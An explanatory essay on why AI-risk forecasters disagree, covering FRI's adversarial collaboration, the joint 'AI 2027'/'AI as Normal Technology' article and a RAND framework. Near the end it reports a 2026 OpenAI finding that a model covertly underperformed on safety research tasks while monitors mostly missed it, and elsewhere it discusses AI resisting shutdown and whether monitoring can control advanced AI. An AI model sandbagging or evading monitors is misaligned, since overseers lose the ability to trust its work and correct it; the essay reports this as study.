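Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that people hadn't engaged with the other side or didn't understand it. Each participant had engaged for 25 to 100 hours. To check understanding, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers.

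The concerned group reproduced the sceptics' case well, including the arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics' account of the concerned group's case covered rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure on developers. But when the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right.

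The omission matters because that argument is the reverse of the sceptics' main one. In the earlier example, extinction required five steps with an 80% chance each, which made it about 33% likely. If survival requires five such steps instead, extinction is about 67% likely. One participant called these two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". People who can list an opponent's arguments but miss the starting point may still not see why the opponent finds them convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

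Incivility is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and four were dissatisfied, three of them in the concerned group. Blake used the words "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding" when summing up one of the concerned group's arguments, presumably joking about how the sceptics looked to that group.

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things by 2030. They did, but no single question accounted for much of the gap. One reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already makes 0.1%. A sceptic that confident has to expect small changes. Rosenberg and colleagues add that 2030 is early in the period up to 2100, and that someone might still find better questions. They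 also asked about each event separately, so they couldn't tell how people would react if several surprising things happened together.

They found more support for the third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the long term, and for a fourth, that they trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future usually fail. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to follow an argument through several theoretical steps. Ngo thought a similar difference over abstract arguments had limited his discussion with Yudkowsky.

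Commenters on the forum questioned this last explanation. One said it would be a real difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, and that otherwise it might be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples. On this view, people reason theoretically *because* they are concerned.

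The first commenter agreed that this was probably the cause but said it didn't rescue the argument. In the commenter's view, a long argument's failure to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it, especially when its supporters would be among the most important people in history if they were right. This has some force, but the forecasters earned their records on questions about the next year or two. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. They propose repeating the exercise on a different subject to see whether the same people still differ over theory.

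The researchers also mention influences that have little to do with evidence. The sceptics tended to meet deadlines and spend longer on each question, which may reflect a difference in personality. Nobody measured personality, though, and the sceptics may have had more free time.

### Objections to the sample and the wording

Each group had only 11 people, so Rosenberg and colleagues checked how much luck affected the rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the same participants, allowing repeats. The concerned group's top questions mostly stayed near the top. The sceptics' order was largely noise, although the question about superforecasters changing their minds usually ranked high.

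The way FRI chose participants also limits what the result can show. It picked them because they disagreed strongly, so only four of the 22 started with a middling estimate of the risk, between 3% and 10%. The sceptics had already been through a tournament designed to encourage persuasion and had finished below 1%, which suggests that they were unusually hard to persuade. Some of the concerned group were recommended by the funder, which answers the complaint that the tournament lacked capable advocates for AI risk but makes the group a poor guide to what AI experts in general think. The project also had no comparison group that made forecasts without talking to opponents, so we can't tell whether the small changes would have happened anyway.

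The wording of the best crux also drew criticism. Several definitions confused a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong. They thought one version of the test would be far harder than the others for models that run on specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers. A sceptic in the project complained instead that a model might pass in a very weak form ("Yes, but only barely").

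Vague wording can make people appear to disagree when they don't. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system holding off governments, and a sceptic may picture one that meets the definition on a technicality. They would give different answers even if they would react the same way to any particular event. Rosenberg and colleagues accept this criticism and say better wording would reduce the problem but not remove it.

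Answers also changed when people thought for longer. One question was about a scenario in which AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37%. After about an hour on a slightly clarified version, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Individual answers to the second version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people presumably thought disasters would frighten governments into acting.

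The most serious doubt is whether people know what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Their median estimate would be 20% if the United States adopted at least four of 12 listed proposals, and about 23% if it didn't. Yet during the project three of them lowered their estimates because of the political response, one from 60% to 30%. If people are this bad at predicting their own reactions, a question that scores zero might still be a crux.

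### How the forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated progress most.

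The Olympiad gold medal that settled Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky was one of the surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute says superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 and experts 8.6%. The result favours the experts by a factor of about 3.7, although both groups thought the medal very unlikely.

These scores cover everyone in the tournament, not the 22 people in the later project. All the sceptics had taken part in the tournament, but FRI recruited the concerned group separately, so the scores may be weak evidence about that group. The superforecasters' errors about the speed of AI progress don't show that they were wrong about extinction, but the errors do weaken one of the sceptics' reasons for confidence, that dangerous AI would take a long time to arrive.

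Most of the project's questions run until 2030. One asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Under the question's rules, a panel has to decide whether prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of the solution. People could dispute whether they did, because Alpöge guided the approach.

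The sceptics had given such a solution a median probability of 20%, and the concerned group 10%, so a yes from the panel would favour the sceptics by a factor of two. But neither group expected a solution to change its estimate of the risk much. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. If both groups predicted their own reactions correctly, the proof will have left their disagreement almost unchanged.

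FRI could check this by asking the same 22 people for new estimates now. If many of them give very different estimates, their reasons would show which events changed their minds and whether they had named those events in 2023.

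## The joint article by the authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's project ended with probabilities almost as far apart as when they began. In November 2025, two other groups who disagree about the future of AI published a joint article. Their argument had begun that April, when one group published "AI 2027" and the other published "AI as Normal Technology", each an account of what AI will do.

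### Two pictures of the future

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional company that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI assistants, and once AI can do all of the research, superintelligence follows quickly. The scenario has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and a more hopeful one. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call much of the scenario guesswork, but they included many dates and test scores so that readers could check it.

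Two weeks later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society at about the same pace as electricity or the internet, which they also consider "normal" technologies. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Electric dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, even if the methods improve suddenly.

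The two groups also disagree about how to make AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want to use monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs to keep AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and they think this needs no technical breakthrough. Kokotajlo's group expects such controls to fail against systems much more capable than people, so it considers alignment essential.

### Rebuttal and reply

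Kokotajlo debated Kapoor and Narayanan separately in 2025, and Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, debated Kapoor. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, also published a written rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes six claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, that "speculative" risks deserve less attention, and that it is too early to prepare for distant risks.

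On the first claim, Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that institutions making serious decisions about people, such as predicting crime or illness, mostly use decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project answered that the boldest users set the pace. It cares most about use by the AI companies themselves, which know the technology well and face little regulation.

In its rebuttal, the AI Futures Project likened the safety plan of Princeton's Narayanan and Kapoor to relying on a secure web connection when the Israeli intelligence service wants you dead. The joke was blunt, but it contained a point they could answer, which is that ordinary defences assume an ordinary attacker. The AI Futures Project also praised the pair as discussion partners and called them "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

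Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They welcomed the effort but thought it mostly didn't address their argument. The AI Futures Project considered self-improving AI the key disagreement, but Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it. They think the main obstacles to powerful AI are outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. As with the question that was a crux for Mara but not for Tom, evidence of self-improvement would matter much more to the AI Futures Project than to Narayanan and Kapoor. It would still matter somewhat to them, because they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

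They also disagreed about how much AI is used today. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures may be right, since they measure different things. Asking one sample of doctors how often they use AI, and for what, would settle much of this disagreement without predictions about the future.

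Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer their critics point by point because they expected to talk past them in turn. They preferred moderated conversations and had held eight to ten in the past year. In their experience, people understand each other faster when they can reply immediately, and ask more basic questions when they know they can edit the conversation before publication.

In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen from the "AI 2027" team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Carlini then wrote a first draft of a joint text, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. His role was similar to that of the arbiter in Kahneman's method, although the two sides had no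 experiment to run.

### Eleven points of agreement

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk on 12 November 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen took part on the *AI 2027* side. Scott Alexander, whose arguments Narayanan and Kapoor had singled out in their reply, did not take part.

Much of the text depends on the term "strong AGI". The signatories use it for AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

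| Shared statement | Kind | What the signatories still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Conditional | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Conditional | Whether it is likely |
| 3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Prediction | How much the scores reveal about real work |
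| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Prediction | How long the failures will last |
| 5. AI will be at least as important as the internet | Prediction | How much more important |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved and needs research | Assessment and policy | Whether other controls can make up for poor alignment |
| 7. Current AI must not control critical systems | Policy | Whether to hand over control later |
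| 8. Developers should be open about safety and accept outside audits | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 11. Secret, rapid self-improvement would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Conditional and policy | Whether self-improvement could lead to superintelligence |

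Some of the predictions commit the signatories to less than it seems. Under the third point, they agree only that it is "possible" that a single AI will outscore the best human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. People who put the chance at 20% and 90% could both sign that, just as the CIA's analysts agreed on "serious possibility" while meaning different odds. Similarly, under the fourth point, they agree only that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029.

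Other sentences in the joint article were concessions. In its rebuttal, the AI Futures Project had written that AI appeared to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. A few months later, three of its members agreed that AI's spread through the economy would "continue to be fairly gradual" until strong AGI. Alexander's absence may have made this concession easier. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written sceptically about alignment, agreed that it was important to invest in alignment research and that AI systems would remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations miss.

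The shared policies are mostly ones that make sense under either forecast. Suppose a reporting rule costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if a disaster is otherwise coming. The rule is worth having if the chance of disaster is above 1%. A pause that costs $30 billion and prevents the same harm is worth it only above 30%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 70% should both support the rule, but only the second should support the pause. (The figures are invented.)

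The joint text leaves out the policies that divide the two groups most. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, because they think it concentrates power and makes society less able to cope with surprises. In its rebuttal, the AI Futures Project defends rules for companies and treaties between countries. A reader who read only the list of agreements could easily underestimate this dispute.

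Agreement on the easier policies has not yet led to much. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they have yet to see concrete US federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers. They blame slow policymaking, which more agreement among writers would not fix.

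### Signing the same sentence

The second point is conditional, so two people can both accept it while expecting very different decades. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 70% chance that companies will build and deploy strong AGI within ten years, and Tom thinks there is a 5% chance. Both think life has a 95% chance of becoming radically abnormal if that happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Mara's overall probability of a radically abnormal decade is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%, and Tom's is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%.

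The agreement is real, but part of it comes from the definition of strong AGI. If a machine can do virtually everything people do at lower cost, it is hard to see how the economy could carry on as before.

Still, the first two points together have the form of a double crux: if strong AGI arrives soon, AI won't be normal, and until it arrives, AI will be normal. Sabien would count this as success because it traces the dispute to whether strong AGI is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. That makes their position much easier to refute than when they described it as a worldview in their essay.

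The double crux has two gaps. Kokotajlo's side accepts the second if-then statement only roughly, noting in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. The phrase "developed and deployed" also excludes a system that a company builds but does not release. The eleventh point covers part of that case by calling secret, rapid progress dangerous, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory.

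So the conditional wording doesn't avoid the crux, but it doesn't help resolve it either. To do that, both sides would have to give probabilities and dates for the arrival of strong AGI. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they said that people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

### The shared predictions after a year

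By late 2026, the prediction about benchmarks looked accurate so far, although one of the benchmarks it names had become hard to use. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February that this coding benchmark was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Even a very good model might therefore never reach a perfect score.

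The expected gap between benchmarks and real work also remained. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded their work by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. These tasks are harder than booking a flight, so the results don't show whether AI will handle everyday errands reliably by 2029.

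Events also support the prediction that evaluations would miss misalignment. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without admitting it, and that the company's monitors mostly failed to detect this.

The signatories also expected that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole only moderately, because the remaining parts would limit the overall pace. The evidence on this is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google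 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The signatories' prediction that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently already looks wrong. Alpöge guided Claude towards its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so whether that counts as independent is arguable. But The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) describes a research system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. The prediction holds only if mathematics doesn't count as science, or if "independently" means that the AI must also choose the problem.

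It is too early to compare AI with the internet, or to know whether strong AGI will arrive before 2029. But the signatories may no longer agree about the 2029 forecast. When "AI 2027" came out, Kokotajlo's median date was 2028, so he could hardly have signed a sentence saying that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. By November 2025 he could, though the joint article says that he and his "AI 2027" co-authors agree "only barely". They say that events and a better forecasting model had moved their dates, and they don't credit the debates.

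In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, developments that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive in spring 2029, about 49 months after publication instead of 32. But FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied the scenario's models, reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland drifted towards its own more cautious view during 2025, then "snapped back" towards shorter timelines early in 2026. The scenario's team shortened its forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By the time of his conversation with Erdil in November, Kokotajlo thought AI would probably surpass every human expert before 2029. His agreement on this point had lasted at most a year, though no one had publicly withdrawn from it.

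### Evidence that could separate the two views

Ordinary economic conditions don't yet show which of the two views is right. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, examined whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he found average growth, low unemployment and rising employment even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation, and he took this as support for their view of the labour market, though not of the risks. But both sides had signed the statement that AI would be normal before strong AGI, so both expected roughly this. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same difficulty in 2021, when each thought his own view fitted the present.

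Impressive new models also do little to settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities improve quickly. To be consistent, they also told readers who had come to favour their essay after a disappointing GPT-5 that those readers might not have understood it.

For Kokotajlo's side, the most informative measure would be how much AI speeds up AI research, but this is hard to measure. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated the speed-up for early 2025 because METR had not yet published an important study, which found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. The group still considers its estimates very uncertain.

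A more promising measure is how much practice AI needs to learn a new job. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could not safely let them learn from mistakes on the road. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and sees no reason why AI should always need more practice than people. One reader of the joint text asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn complex travel booking from 10 examples instead of 10,000. Researchers could test this on many jobs that don't appear in the training data. If the number of examples needed fell sharply for most of them, one of the main limits the Princeton essay describes would weaken. If the number stayed high while benchmark scores kept rising, the "AI 2027" scenario would look less likely.

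Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is also testable, but it needs tighter wording. They say that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple automated tools at predicting events such as elections. An AI will struggle to beat people who can consult the same AI, so the rules would have to specify which tools are allowed. An easy win for the AI would contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but a draw would be weaker evidence against the AI Futures Project, which concedes in its rebuttal that human forecasting may already be close to the limit.

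Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to use their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, to give early warning of when AI becomes capable enough to transform a particular field. They think reaching that threshold is necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient. The useful evidence would be whether the field then changed within a couple of years or took decades. The signatories said they were still working together on measures to distinguish the two futures they describe. Those measures would be more useful than the eleven agreements if both sides said in advance how much each result would change their views.

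### The RAND proposal

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the research organisation RAND, starts from what people want to protect, whereas the joint article starts mostly from what people expect. Predd and colleagues argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living alongside it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make building such an arrangement possible. They hope this will turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies.

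The approach could bring in people who disagree about forecasts. Yuan (2026), who introduced the paper to Chinese readers for Fudan University, was struck by its argument that the United States and China both want to avoid losing their capacity for self-determination. The two governments can share this aim without agreeing on when strong AGI will arrive.

But Predd and colleagues argue for their framework without having opponents try it. Its aim is also so broad that people who want opposite things could endorse it. Someone who favours a pause can say that pausing preserves human control, while someone who favours faster development can say that falling behind a rival would destroy that control. The joint article is similarly vague where it relies on words like "possible", but at least some of its predictions could prove wrong.

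In *Framing the Challenge*, RAND's centre for the geopolitics of AGI says it wants to move "beyond definitional disagreements". The two sides in the joint article could agree about strong AGI only after defining it, and they still disagree over whether it is a property of a machine alone or of a machine together with its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the second view, which is one reason they doubt that a laboratory could build strong AGI.

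Researchers could test RAND's framework by randomly assigning pairs of opponents to start from shared aims, a list of forecasts, or no particular framework. Each pair would then write a policy that both would sign. Outsiders who didn't know which framework each pair had used could judge how specific the policies were and whether they required either side to give anything up.
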